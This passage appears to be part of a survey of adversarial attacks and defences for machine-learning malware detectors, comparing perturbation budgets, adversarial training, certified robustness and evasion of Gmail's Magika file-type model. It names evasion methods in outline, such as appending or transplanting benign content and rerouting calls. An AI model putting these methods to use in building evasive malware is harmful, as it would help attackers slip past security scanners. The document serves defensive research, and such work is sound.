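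The attacker is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. At each step it chooses what kind of change to make, where in the report to make it and how to produce the new text. It receives a reward of 1 if the detector labels the report benign and 0 if it runs out of changes. The defender then retrains the detector on the altered reports, the agent learns to attack the new detector, and the cycle repeats 15 times. For the final test, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch, because the detector may have learned to resist only the old agent's attacks.

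| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes (%) | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.1 |
| Feasible changes only | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.1 |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so the numerical limit would let the attacker double or triple that number. The restriction comes almost entirely from the list of permitted changes. After training, a detector that sorted malware into families relied most on system functions, the one category whose entries the attacker can't replace. Tong and colleagues' conserved PDF features worked similarly, except that the defender identified them beforehand instead of finding them through training.

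Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also state a theorem that if the best possible agent, limited to a given set of changes, succeeds with probability 1 − p, then the detector is robust to those changes with probability p. This follows almost directly from the definition of the reward. The theorem doesn't show that the trained agent is the best possible one, so the 0% success rate doesn't certify robustness.

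The test has other limits. The malware came from only three families, and the new agent had the same list of changes as the old one. The researchers also edited the reports directly instead of modifying the programs and running them. Editing reports took 45 hours for a full training session, while running every modified program for 150 seconds would have taken an average of seven years. The researchers confirmed by hand, on a few programs, that real malware can make such changes and still work.

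McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tested a similar method on Android. Their agent chooses which pieces of benign code to transplant into an app. They compared it with the older transplantation attack, giving both the same pieces of code, so the attacks could make the same changes and differed only in how they searched. Training on the agent's examples cut the success rate of both attacks to below 17%. Training on the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new agent.

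Rubik's two realistic attacks changed apps in different ways, which could explain why protection against one didn't carry over to the other. That can't explain McFadden and colleagues' result. Even when training and attack allow the same changes, a weak search during training leaves much of the permitted set unexplored, as in the Windows experiments of Al-Dujaili and colleagues.

McFadden and colleagues also gave the attacker pieces of code that the defender had not used in training, and the protection shrank as the attacker's collection grew. The pool of available code is part of the attacker's budget here too, and it grows whenever somebody publishes another benign app. Retraining the detector on newer apps restored its detection rate but weakened its robustness, unless the retraining also included attacked apps.

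### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies test different things. Bostani and colleagues limit the attacker to the budget the defender trained with, so their results show whether training at 50 changes protects against real attacks of at most 50 changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues put no such limit on AIMED, whose files moved far beyond anything PGD had generated. Training that takes little compute could look useful in the first setting and useless in the second even if the detectors were equally good.

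The two studies also used different classifiers. One retrained a random forest once on examples that came from a neural network and took little compute to generate, but this failed to protect it against AIMED. Rubik's best results with such examples came from neural networks that generated new examples against themselves throughout training. Its decision trees often gained less robustness. These differences may also explain why more examples didn't help in the first study but did in Rubik, whose neural networks often became more robust when the share of malware attacked during training rose from 10% to 100%.

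The measured benefit of realistic training depends heavily on the attack used to test it. AIMED-trained detectors faced only AIMED, and the sandbox-report detectors faced a new agent limited to the list of changes used in training. Both did very well. Rubik's network scored 63.6% against the attack it had trained on and 0.3% against the other, so it would also have looked well protected without the second test. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that defenders should train on all the feasible changes and only those. The evidence supports this advice best when the defender can list the changes, as with entries in a report. The advice is harder to follow for Android apps, where no list covers all the code an attacker might borrow. Training on a varied feature-space attack may be safer there, at least for a neural network.

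### The return of the L0 bound

In their transplantation paper, Pierazzi, Cortellazzi and Cavallaro rejected norms as a measure of the attacker's effort and criticised Grosse and colleagues for limiting the attack to 20 features. Rubik, which the three later co-wrote, caps the same transplantation attack at between 5 and 100 changed features.

The two positions are compatible if the bound is used to compare defences rather than to model an attacker's effort. Bostani and colleagues argue that matching the limits in training and testing makes comparisons between defences meaningful, and that L0 is the usual choice for yes/no features. This reasoning doesn't require an attacker to find 55 changes harder than 50. Their realistic attacks must also satisfy the constraints on working apps, so the L0 limit adds to those constraints instead of replacing them.

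Their threat model still gives the bound some of its old meaning, since they say that a higher limit raises the attacker's risk of being detected or breaking the app. The repeated transplantation tests by Scano and colleagues only weakly support this, because many of the feature changes were unintended side effects. A cap of 5 or 10 changed features therefore rules out many working, evasive apps.

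Relative robustness subtracts the ordinary detector's score, so adversarial training isn't credited for those excluded apps, which are still just as dangerous. A score at a budget of 10 can help a defender choose between two training methods, but it is a poor guide to how much transplanted malware would get through.

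## Numeric feature vectors: epsilon values taken from image research

The number of changed features fully describes the size of a perturbation to yes/no features, but a numeric feature can change by a little or a lot. Many Windows malware detectors use numeric features, such as file size, the number of imported functions or the share of each byte value. They also use hashing, a formula that assigns thousands of possible names to a fixed number of positions in the vector. These features have very different ranges, so engineers scale them before training. A scaled vector looks much like an image, and some researchers attack it with L∞ budgets from image research, such as 8/255.

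### What 8/255 allows

In a photograph, 8/255 is eight of the 255 steps between black and white. In a program's feature vector, its meaning depends on the feature. A common method, min-max scaling, maps the smallest value of a feature, a, to 0 and the largest, b, to 1:

x′ = (x − a) / (b − a)

A change of ε in the scaled value is therefore a change of ε · (b − a) in the original units. Since 8/255 is about 0.0314, the same budget allows very different changes:

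| Feature | Range before scaling | Largest change at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 0 to 10 MB | about 314 KB |
| Number of imported functions | 0 to 500 | about 16 |
| Yes/no flag, such as "has a digital signature" | 0 or 1 | 0.03 |

The file size budget lets a 100 KB program more than quadruple in size but rules out appending a megabyte, even though that is no harder to do. The budget also scales with the largest file in the training data, so if that file were 100 MB instead of 10 MB, the same ε would allow a change of 3.1 MB. The flag cannot change at all, like any binary feature under a small L∞ budget.

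Under standardisation, the other common method, ε is measured in standard deviations. If a share p of files has a flag, the flag's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. Switching the flag therefore moves the scaled value by at least 2, and by about 10 if only 1% of files have it. The L∞ budgets in the studies below never exceed 0.5, so they don't allow a flag to be switched under this scaling either.

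### A detector that reads files as pictures

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested perturbation budgets from image research on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that its operators retrain every month on older files and 500 newly labelled ones. AdvDA converts each file into an image, rather than into numeric features like those in the table, and classifies the image with a neural network pretrained on photographs. The researchers copied the settings of their PGD attack from DART, a defence that its designers had tested only on image classification.

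The researchers trained three variants of DART with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, then attacked every model at both budgets. At a 2% false alarm rate, the 8/255 attack evaded the models trained at 2/255 in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the variant. It evaded the best model trained at 8/255 in 9% of cases. The researchers conclude that the training budget must match the strength of the expected attack.

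The evaluation also included MalGuise, a black-box attack that edits the program itself. It reroutes some function calls through added code that does not change what the program does, and it uses only the detector's score. It is limited to six rounds of edits, 40 attempts per round and a 5% increase in file size. The table gives averages over five monthly tests and three false alarm rates, so the best PGD-trained model has 12.1% here instead of 9%.

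| Training | Evasion by PGD at 2/255 (%) | Evasion by PGD at 8/255 (%) | Evasion by MalGuise (%) | Unaltered malware detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD at 2/255, best variant | 3.2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD at 8/255, best variant | 1.2 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| MalGuise on new malware | 100 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise on old and new malware | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

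Training at 8/255 lowered detection by almost 13 points and gave no clear protection against MalGuise. The six PGD-trained models had evasion rates between 10.2% and 15.0%, but the undefended model's rate varied by almost nine points from month to month, so these differences could be due to chance. Training on MalGuise's own files worked better, and it didn't change detection when the researchers used only new malware.

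Li, Akil and Bertino treat PGD and MalGuise as two threats that need separate defences, but they ran PGD on the images and did not turn the altered images back into programs. In the usual conversion each byte becomes one pixel, so under a budget of 8/255 every byte could change by up to eight. On an ordinary PC processor, the byte value 232 begins a function call and 233 begins a jump, so changing a byte by one can turn one instruction into another. The 100% evasion rate is therefore evidence about the neural network and doesn't show that any malware author could achieve it.

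The 12.9% for MalGuise probably understates the risk from real files. To make the comparison fair, each test used only malware that all nine models detected, between 54 and 541 files. One of those models caught less than a third of malware, so the test files were the easiest to recognise. Against a different detector, which reads raw bytes, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Small budgets on standardised features

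Two other 2026 studies apply L∞ budgets to numeric features. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, attacked a neural network with 2,381 standardised features, assuming an attacker who knows the network's parameters. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest with 30 standardised features. Their attacker can't see inside the forest, so it trains a neural network to imitate the forest and attacks that. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

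| L∞ budget, in standard deviations | Acharya and Zhang, iterated FGSM | Alevcan and colleagues, FGSM | Alevcan and colleagues, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 | 23.2 | 19.7 |
| 0.05 | 22.4 | 32.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.10 | 72.0 | 45.4 | 36.2 |
| 0.15 | not tested | 52.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.20 | not tested | 52.7 | 45.2 |

In the first study, the detector looks robust at an epsilon of 0.02 and broken at 0.10. Neither value corresponds to anything a malware author does, so a reader has no basis outside the experiment for choosing between the two results. The steep rise in attack success is expected from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, because changes of a tenth of a standard deviation add up across 2,381 features. Real attacks tend to change some features a great deal and leave most alone.

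When Acharya and Zhang added a penalty on the L2 norm of the change, the penalty limited the attack more than the stated budget did. The attack succeeded only 3.1% of the time at a budget of 0.10 and 3.5% at 0.20. The penalty weight λ limits the attack in a similar way in the PDF experiments of Tong and colleagues.

The success rates reported by Alevcan and colleagues count every wrong label, on benign files as well as malware, including the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassified without an attack. At a budget of 0.01, the attack therefore added only about seven percentage points to this rate. At 0.15, however, FGSM cut the share of malware detected from 89.3% to 47.5%.

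Their main finding is that one-step FGSM succeeded more often than PGD, which they attribute to PGD overfitting to the stand-in network. Part of the gap comes from PGD using less of the budget. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε, while PGD's changes were on average 21% shorter in L2. But PGD at ε = 0.15 still succeeded slightly less often than FGSM at ε = 0.10, even though its changes were about 16% longer, so length doesn't explain the whole gap.

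Alevcan and colleagues state that they did not map the altered vectors back to valid Windows files. Their features make it unlikely that any valid file matches those vectors. Five of the 30 features are flags, such as whether the file has a signature, and FGSM gives each of them a value that is neither yes nor no. Another feature is the average of the 256 entries in the byte histogram. An attacker can't set this average independently, because it is the file size divided by 256 if the histogram holds counts, and always 1/256 if it holds shares.

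They call their results an upper bound on how well attacks transfer, but this holds only if attackers stay within the budget and have no better search method. An attacker who appends a large amount of data exceeds the budget.

### A budget meant to preserve functionality

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, make the stronger claim that their ε is "chosen to preserve malware functionality". They tested FGSM with ε at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the 2,381 features of EMBER, and PGD at 0.1. Their defence lowers the precision of the features when the detector is uncertain, and consults a second model. It cut the success rate of FGSM at ε = 0.3 from 68.4% to 31.2%.

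They don't explain how a limit on distance preserves functionality, and Tong and colleagues' example of a deleted PDF script shows that it doesn't always do so. They also don't state how they scaled the features, so a reader can't convert an epsilon of 0.3 into kilobytes or imports.

They do report a test of attacks that keep Windows files intact, with the share of files that passed each of four checks:

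| Check | Passed (%) | Attack success (%) | Functionality preserved (%) | Overall success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File structure | 94.2 | 28.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| Section integrity | 91.8 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Import table | 96.1 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Entropy within bounds | 87.3 | 32.1 | 28.0 | 24.4 |
| Combined | 92.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 |

The "combined" pass rate is the average of the four checks. If a file had to pass all of them, the rate could not exceed 87.3%. In each of the first four rows, "functionality preserved" is the success rate multiplied by the pass rate, and "overall success" is that product multiplied by the pass rate again, so both columns look calculated rather than measured.

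The paper doesn't describe how the researchers built the altered files or report whether they ran any. EMBER contains extracted features but no programs, so they would have had to get the malware elsewhere. Even a file that passes all four checks may no longer work as malware. Neither this study nor the one by Alevcan and colleagues shows that its perturbed vectors correspond to working malware.

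### A separate radius for each feature

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, keep the norm but let the attacker change some features more than others. They replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix of weights. If Ω is diagonal, each feature i has its own weight Ωᵢᵢ, and the attacker can change that feature alone by up to ε / Ωᵢᵢ. A higher weight means a smaller radius. The researchers tried four ways to set the weights.

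Correlation-based weighting makes the weight of feature i proportional to 1/|ρᵢ|, where ρᵢ is the correlation between that feature and the malware label. Features that correlate more strongly with the label get a smaller weight and therefore a larger radius. For example, the attacker can move a feature with a correlation of 0.8 four times as far as one with a correlation of 0.2.

**Shapley values** measure how much each feature contributes to a model's output. The weight on feature i is proportional to 1/|sᵢ|, where sᵢ is its Shapley value, so the budget again allows larger changes to influential features.

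The covariance-based constraint limits the Mahalanobis distance of a change δ, √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ε, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8, raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.05, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 3.16. Both changes have an L2 length of 1.41, but the second breaks the usual relationship between the features. The researchers computed Σ from all the training files or from the benign ones alone.

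An **expert mask** allows changes only to features that an attacker is known to change. It has to block changes to the other features, because a weight of zero in the formula would give them an unlimited radius.

The researchers used these limits for adversarial training on EMBER and tested the networks on 9,000 altered Windows files. The attacks added bytes to malware without changing its core function. Some added blocks chosen to lower a detector's score, and others added a constant value or text from a software licence. To compare the limits fairly, the researchers set ε so that the average L2 length of the training perturbations was about the same for each limit. The table gives the percentage of altered files that the networks still detected. Networks with ordinary training detected 73%.

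| Average L2 length | Uniform | Correlation | Shapley values | Covariance of benign files | Expert mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| 6.7 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 11 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| 18 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 95.8 |

Weights derived from data helped by at most three points, and at a length of 18 by about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. The mask helped much more. At a length of 25 it was seven points ahead, and its result was still improving while the uniform limit's had begun to worsen. Accuracy on unaltered files stayed between 94.9% and 96.3%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

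The mask requires the most knowledge about the attacker. Erdemir and colleagues observed that the attacks in their test affected only three groups of features: the byte histogram, a histogram that combines byte values with entropy, and information about the file's sections. They then trained on changes to exactly those groups, which they describe as the best case for expert knowledge. It is unclear how well the mask would work against an attacker who changes the import table.

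The other weights can be computed without information about attackers, using only training data and, for Shapley values, a model. Their gains depend on assumptions about what attackers do. Correlation weights assume that attackers change the features most closely tied to the label, although an informative feature can be very hard to change. Covariance weights assume that altered malware keeps the relationships between features found in ordinary files. Padding a file breaks the relationship between file size and imports, because it raises the size without adding imports.

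The researchers aimed the score-lowering attacks at three fixed models and reused the resulting files against every defended network, so these results do not cover attacks adapted to the defences. In a separate test on PDF files, EvadeML failed on 92.9% of files when the network was trained with the benign covariance weights, 87.4% with uniform limits and 11.1% with ordinary training. None of the weights forces counts to be whole numbers or flags to be 0 or 1, so the training examples may still match no real file.

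### Budgets in money

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, published by Klim Kireev and colleagues in 2023, measures the cost of the attacker's changes in money, following the same reasoning as Dalvi's spammer. A monetary budget puts kilobytes, imports and flags on one scale without assuming that a change of one standard deviation is equally hard for each.

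A price-based budget for malware would allow very different changes from an L∞ budget. Appending 314 KB or 3 MB costs almost nothing, so both would be allowed. Obtaining a trusted digital signature may cost a lot, but an attacker who can afford one could change the whole signature flag instead of 3% of it. The defender needs a price for every change and an estimate of what a successful infection is worth to the attacker. Both differ between a petty criminal and a state agency, and prices drop when somebody publishes a tool that automates a change.

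### Counting features and learning the rules

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) argues that L0 is the best norm outside image research because distances across features with different units are not meaningful, and because knowing which features an attacker can move matters more than knowing how far the attacker can move every feature.

One method adds domain constraints, which are rules that link features in real data. In network traffic, for example, certain flags occur only in connections that use the TCP protocol. The method learns these rules from examples by starting with every possible rule of a given form and removing any that a real example breaks. Suppose the data has two yes/no features and the only examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The remaining rules then require the two features to be equal.

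The researchers tested the method on network traffic and phishing websites, not malware. Up to 82% of the examples that PGD produced broke the learned rules. They then tried to repair each one by changing up to a fifth of its features. This raised the classifiers' accuracy under attack by as much as 34%, partly because they counted any example they could not repair as correctly classified. After ten steps, an attack that changes one feature at a time broke the rules in at most 10% of cases, compared with almost 60% for PGD.

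This repair needs no list of the attacker's tools, but it treats any combination missing from the data as impossible. In testing, 1.7% of genuine connections broke the learned rules, and malware authors can deliberately produce combinations that nobody has collected. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of features. The researchers first cut the traffic data from 41 features to 11, so a detector with 2,381 features would need its feature set drastically reduced.

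In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) let an expert write the rules for how features can change. For Windows malware, they listed 88 features that an attacker can't change and seven relationships between features that must hold. For example, the number of individual import flags set to 1 can't exceed the file's total import count. An L∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't enforce this rule, so it lets the count fall by 15 while every flag stays practically the same.

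An existing attack that ignored the seven rules relating the features fooled a random forest on 52% of 1,308 malicious files, but none of the altered vectors obeyed the rules. MoEvA2 searches for small changes that fool the detector and obey the rules, and it succeeded on 39.3% of files. Writing the rules requires an expert who knows the file format and which features the attacker cannot change. But a vector can obey all seven rules without corresponding to a working file, and training on MoEvA2's vectors did not help the detector of Dyrmishi and colleagues against AIMED.

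## Raw bytes: counting changes, insertions and deletions

Some detectors read the file itself instead of extracted features, so their input is the program's bytes in order, each a number from 0 to 255. Every altered input is then a file that could be saved to disk, which isn't true of an altered DREBIN or EMBER vector. Most of those files would not run, though, because a single wrong byte can break a program. An attacker with a byte budget therefore has to use it on bytes that can change without breaking the program.

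### Bytes as symbols

The usual test subject is MalConv, the network that Fleshman and colleagues fitted with non-negative weights. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, designed it to read about two million bytes at once:

1. An embedding layer replaces each byte with eight numbers, which the network learns during training.
2. The network divides the file into windows of 500 bytes, and 128 filters each give every window a score.
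3. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest score from anywhere in the file.
4. The final layers turn these 128 scores into a verdict.

Because of the third step, a suspicious pattern counts wherever it appears. This matters because the parts of a Windows program can come in almost any order.

The embedding layer is there because the numeric difference between two bytes doesn't measure how different their meanings are. Raff and colleagues point out that feeding in the raw numbers would imply that some byte values are closer together than others, when a byte's meaning depends on its context. The same byte can be part of a letter, a memory address or an instruction. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) describes bytes as categorical data with no defined metric. Changing a function call (232) to a jump (233) gives an L1 distance of 1 and changing it to 17 gives 215, but L0 counts each as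 one change because both replace one symbol with another. The embedding places some bytes closer together than others, but retraining the network would change those distances, so they can't measure an attacker's effort.

These models also differ in how much of a file they read. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) notes that MalConv cuts off anything beyond two megabytes. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained a transformer, a newer type of network, on only the first 50,000 bytes. It was 98.35% accurate, compared with 95.71% for a MalConv model given the same input, and reading 200,000 bytes hardly helped. A budget that counts bytes in the whole file therefore includes many beyond the cut-off, where changes can't affect the model's output.

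### One insertion, 996,000 changed positions

L0 distance works for overwritten bytes but fails when the attacker inserts one. If an attacker inserts a single byte at the front of a file of 1,000,000 random bytes, each position now holds the byte that used to be on its left. Two random bytes differ with probability 255/256, so about 996,000 of the million positions change. Fewer would change in a real program, which contains long runs of identical bytes, but the number would still be very large. An L0 budget of 1,000 bytes therefore rules out this insertion but lets the attacker overwrite 1,000 bytes scattered through the program's code, which would almost certainly break it.

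Edit distance is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another, so inserting one byte counts as one change. It also applies to files of different lengths, for which Hamming distance is undefined unless the shorter file is padded.

Edit distance can also misrepresent an attacker's effort. Moving a 10,000-byte block to another part of the file can count as 20,000 edits (10,000 deletions and 10,000 insertions), although a tool does it in one operation. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem for PDF files by counting subtrees, but raw bytes have no such structure.

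### The file-type model in Gmail

Google checks email attachments for malware in stages, because running the most thorough scanners on every file would be too slow. A quick check looks for known malware, a second step identifies the file's type, and a scanner specialised in that type then examines the file. One of the tools in the second step is Magika, Google's open-source neural network. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) measures how many bytes an attacker must change before Magika misidentifies the type, which can send the file to the wrong scanner.

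The first test ignored whether the altered files still worked. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes misled Magika 90% of the time. The second test allowed changes only to bytes that don't affect how the file works. For seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript files, reaching 90% took 13 bytes, and with no limit on the number of bytes changed, every attack succeeded. Keeping the files working thus seems to have more than doubled the budget needed, although the two figures come from different sets of files. In both tests the attacker knew every parameter, because Gmail was using the published model.

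Nasr and colleagues accept that the usual reasons for limiting changes to images, which depend on human perception, do not apply to malware. They still use the number of bytes edited as a rough measure of attack difficulty and as a way to compare defences.

The count is more informative for Magika than it would be for a whole program, because the model reads only 1,536 bytes (512 each from the beginning, middle and end of the file) and the attacker cannot change any that the file needs. Thirteen bytes are 0.85% of this input but only about 0.0003% of a 5 MB file, so the share of the file greatly understates the change.

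That limit is much higher than 13. Nasr and colleagues estimate that in formats that tolerate comments or extra metadata, including PDFs and most executables, an attacker can typically control at least 2,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. Magika reads the first 512 of these, and the attacker would then control at least 464 of them. So the figure of 13 describes the weakness of the model, and an attacker who needed to change 100 bytes could usually do so.

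The researchers also tested the whole system, with Google's permission. Gmail delivered an altered malicious PDF to a second account they controlled. Magika was one of several checks, and getting past the others took further changes not counted in the 13 bytes.

### Training at 5, 10 and 15 bytes

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that Google could deploy. They assumed Google would keep its new model secret, so an attacker would have to train stand-in models on similar data, attack those and hope the altered files also fooled the real one. Retraining Magika from a different random starting point reduced the attack's success rate to 35% at 10 changed bytes. But an attacker who trained many stand-ins and fooled all of them at once did nearly as well as one with access to the real model.

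Adversarial training helped only within narrow limits. Nasr and colleagues trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Robustness improved against attacks of about five bytes, but attacks that exceeded the training budget succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with training at 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15. An attacker may have hundreds of bytes available, so a defence limited to 15 is of little use, and they did not pursue it.

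Part of the weakness may come from how the training examples were made. The min-max method of Mądry and colleagues attacks the network being trained, but here the search attacked the published model. The private model therefore learned to resist changes that exploit the published model's errors, which may differ from its own.

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, to each 16-byte block. In standard AES, one round spreads a changed byte over four bytes of its block, and two rounds spread it over all 16. Extra rounds therefore hide more from the attacker, but they also destroy patterns the network uses, and accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds.

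Against the scrambled model, an attacker who had trained 512 stand-ins with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Comparing this with the earlier result of 13 bytes for 90% success exaggerates the gain, because the earlier attacker had the real model. An attacker with the defended model and its key would still do better than the stand-in attack, and changing many bytes at random can also make the network misclassify files. The defence removes the advantage that the open-source release gave attackers. The byte count helps establish this, even though changing 50 bytes is easy in most file formats.

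### A certificate that counts edits

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for edit distance. Like the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues, it uses randomized smoothing, a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. *RS-Del* makes each copy by deleting each byte with probability p and closing the gaps. At p = 99.5%, a file of a million bytes shrinks to about 5,000 in each copy. Over 1,000 copies, the detector reads about 99% of the bytes at least once.

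The method only deletes bytes, but the certificate also covers insertions and replacements. The proof uses the longest common subsequence of two files, the longest series of bytes that appears in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes of file x to make x′.

1. The two files share all but r of their bytes, in the same order, so at most r bytes of each lie outside the longest common subsequence.
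2. With a probability of at least pʳ, random deletion removes all of those bytes from x. The same is true of x′.
3. Whenever this happens, the copies come from the common subsequence alone. Both files then produce the same copies equally often, so the votes agree.
4. In the worst case, every other copy of x′ votes for "benign". If a share μ of x's copies vote for "malicious", at least μ − 1 + pʳ of the copies of x′ do too.

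The file stays flagged as long as this last number is above one half. With a unanimous vote (μ = 1) and p = 0.995, this requires 0.995ʳ > 0.5, which holds up to r = 138. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, so the result covers any mixture of r edits. Since the detector can only estimate μ from a sample of copies, the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

The tests used MalConv as the underlying detector on two collections of Windows files. The radius in the table is the number of edits the certificate covers for the median file.

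| Collection | Bytes deleted per copy | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

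At a 99.5% deletion rate, the detector correctly labeled 91% of Sleipnir2 files with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Checking every file within 128 bytes of a given file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries, whereas the certificate takes a few thousand.

On VTFeed, the radius of 68 bytes lowered accuracy by 12 points instead of one. Sleipnir2 may be easier. Its benign files come from a Windows installation with some 300 added packages, and Raff and colleagues had found that models trained on a similar collection learned to recognise Microsoft's software instead of harmless software in general. Signs of Microsoft's software might survive heavy deletion better than the clues that identify malware in a mixed collection like VTFeed, whose files users had submitted to VirusTotal.

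The defender can also enlarge the radius for malware by lowering the share of copies needed to flag a file. If 5% is enough, the median radius rises to 578 bytes for malicious files and falls to 10 for benign ones. This is a good trade, since attackers have little reason to make a benign program look malicious. Another version of the method deletes whole machine instructions instead of bytes. Its radius at 99.5% is still 137, but measured in instructions, many of which are several bytes long.

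### What 137 bytes are worth

Huang and colleagues give one reason to think that a radius of this size is useful. They ran a set of YARA rules, hand-written patterns that security companies use to recognise malware, on a sample of files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most such rules with changes inside the radius. But the test measures how fragile the rules are, and attacks on neural detectors often change far more bytes.

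The researchers ran five published attacks without limiting the number of edits. The smoothed detector in this test deleted 97% of bytes, so its certificates covered at most 22 edits. The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded each detector. For Disp and Slack, the attacker knew the detector's parameters.

| Attack | Median edit distance | Sleipnir2, ordinary | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, ordinary | VTFeed, smoothed |
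|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField (header fields) | 17 bytes | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| HDOS (unused header bytes) | 58 bytes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disp (relocated code) | 17.2 KB | 73.8 | 56.7 | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| Slack (non-functional bytes) | 34.7 KB | 57.9 | 85.3 | 96.0 | 43.9 |
| GAMMA (added benign content) | 2.1 MB | 99.2 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 100 |

The two attacks small enough for a certificate of 137 bytes hardly ever worked on the ordinary detector, so the certificate rules out attacks that were already failing. The successful attacks changed files by at least 125 times that radius. Smoothing made some of them less successful, but the gains were uneven and the proof doesn't explain them. GAMMA's success on Sleipnir2 appears to fall from 99.2% to 54.1%, but 99.6% of the files it had built against the ordinary detector also evaded the smoothed one. The direct search against the smoothed detector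 had evidently stalled, and an attacker could use the files built against the ordinary one instead.

A larger radius can't solve the problem of appended content. If an attacker adds r bytes, deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, so the certificate requires pʳ to be above one half even when the original vote is unanimous. For r = 2.1 million, p would have to be so close to 1 that a file of a million bytes would keep, on average, a third of a byte per copy, which is too little for any detector to work with. A monotonic detector can handle appended content of any length, but it doesn't protect against replaced bytes, which this certificate covers.

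Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough proxy for the attacker's effort, because many attacks make small local edits one after another and the distance grows with the number of steps. They accept that GAMMA arguably falls outside their threat model. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves out the easiest kind of change, since adding two megabytes takes little more effort than adding two kilobytes.

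### Budgets as a share of the file

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, set their budget as a maximum increase in file size of 1%, 3% or 5%. For a 500 KB file, 1% is 5,000 bytes, about 36 times the certified radius of 137. They trained MalConv on three attacks that keep the program working. Disp relocates code, Kreuk appends bytes, and IPR replaces instructions in place. IPR adds nothing to the file, so it has no numerical budget and is limited only by the need to preserve the program's behaviour.

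Making the training examples was the main obstacle. At the speed of earlier attacks, one pass through the training data with IPR would have taken about 31 years. The researchers made the attacks faster, stopped each after a few rounds and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes, which cut the time to between one and ten days. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), again tried to make training and testing faster.

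In the best cases, training on an attack cut its success rate from 90% to 5% for Disp, from 26% to 6% for IPR and from 84% to 30% for Kreuk. These rates are for 100 malicious files, with the detector's threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign files.

Training at 1% protected against attacks at 3% and 5% about as well as training at those larger budgets did. For appended bytes, training at the larger budgets made the model much worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk examples at all three budgets, the model's detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, and the attacks succeeded more often than before. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold so high that most malware scored below it even without being altered.

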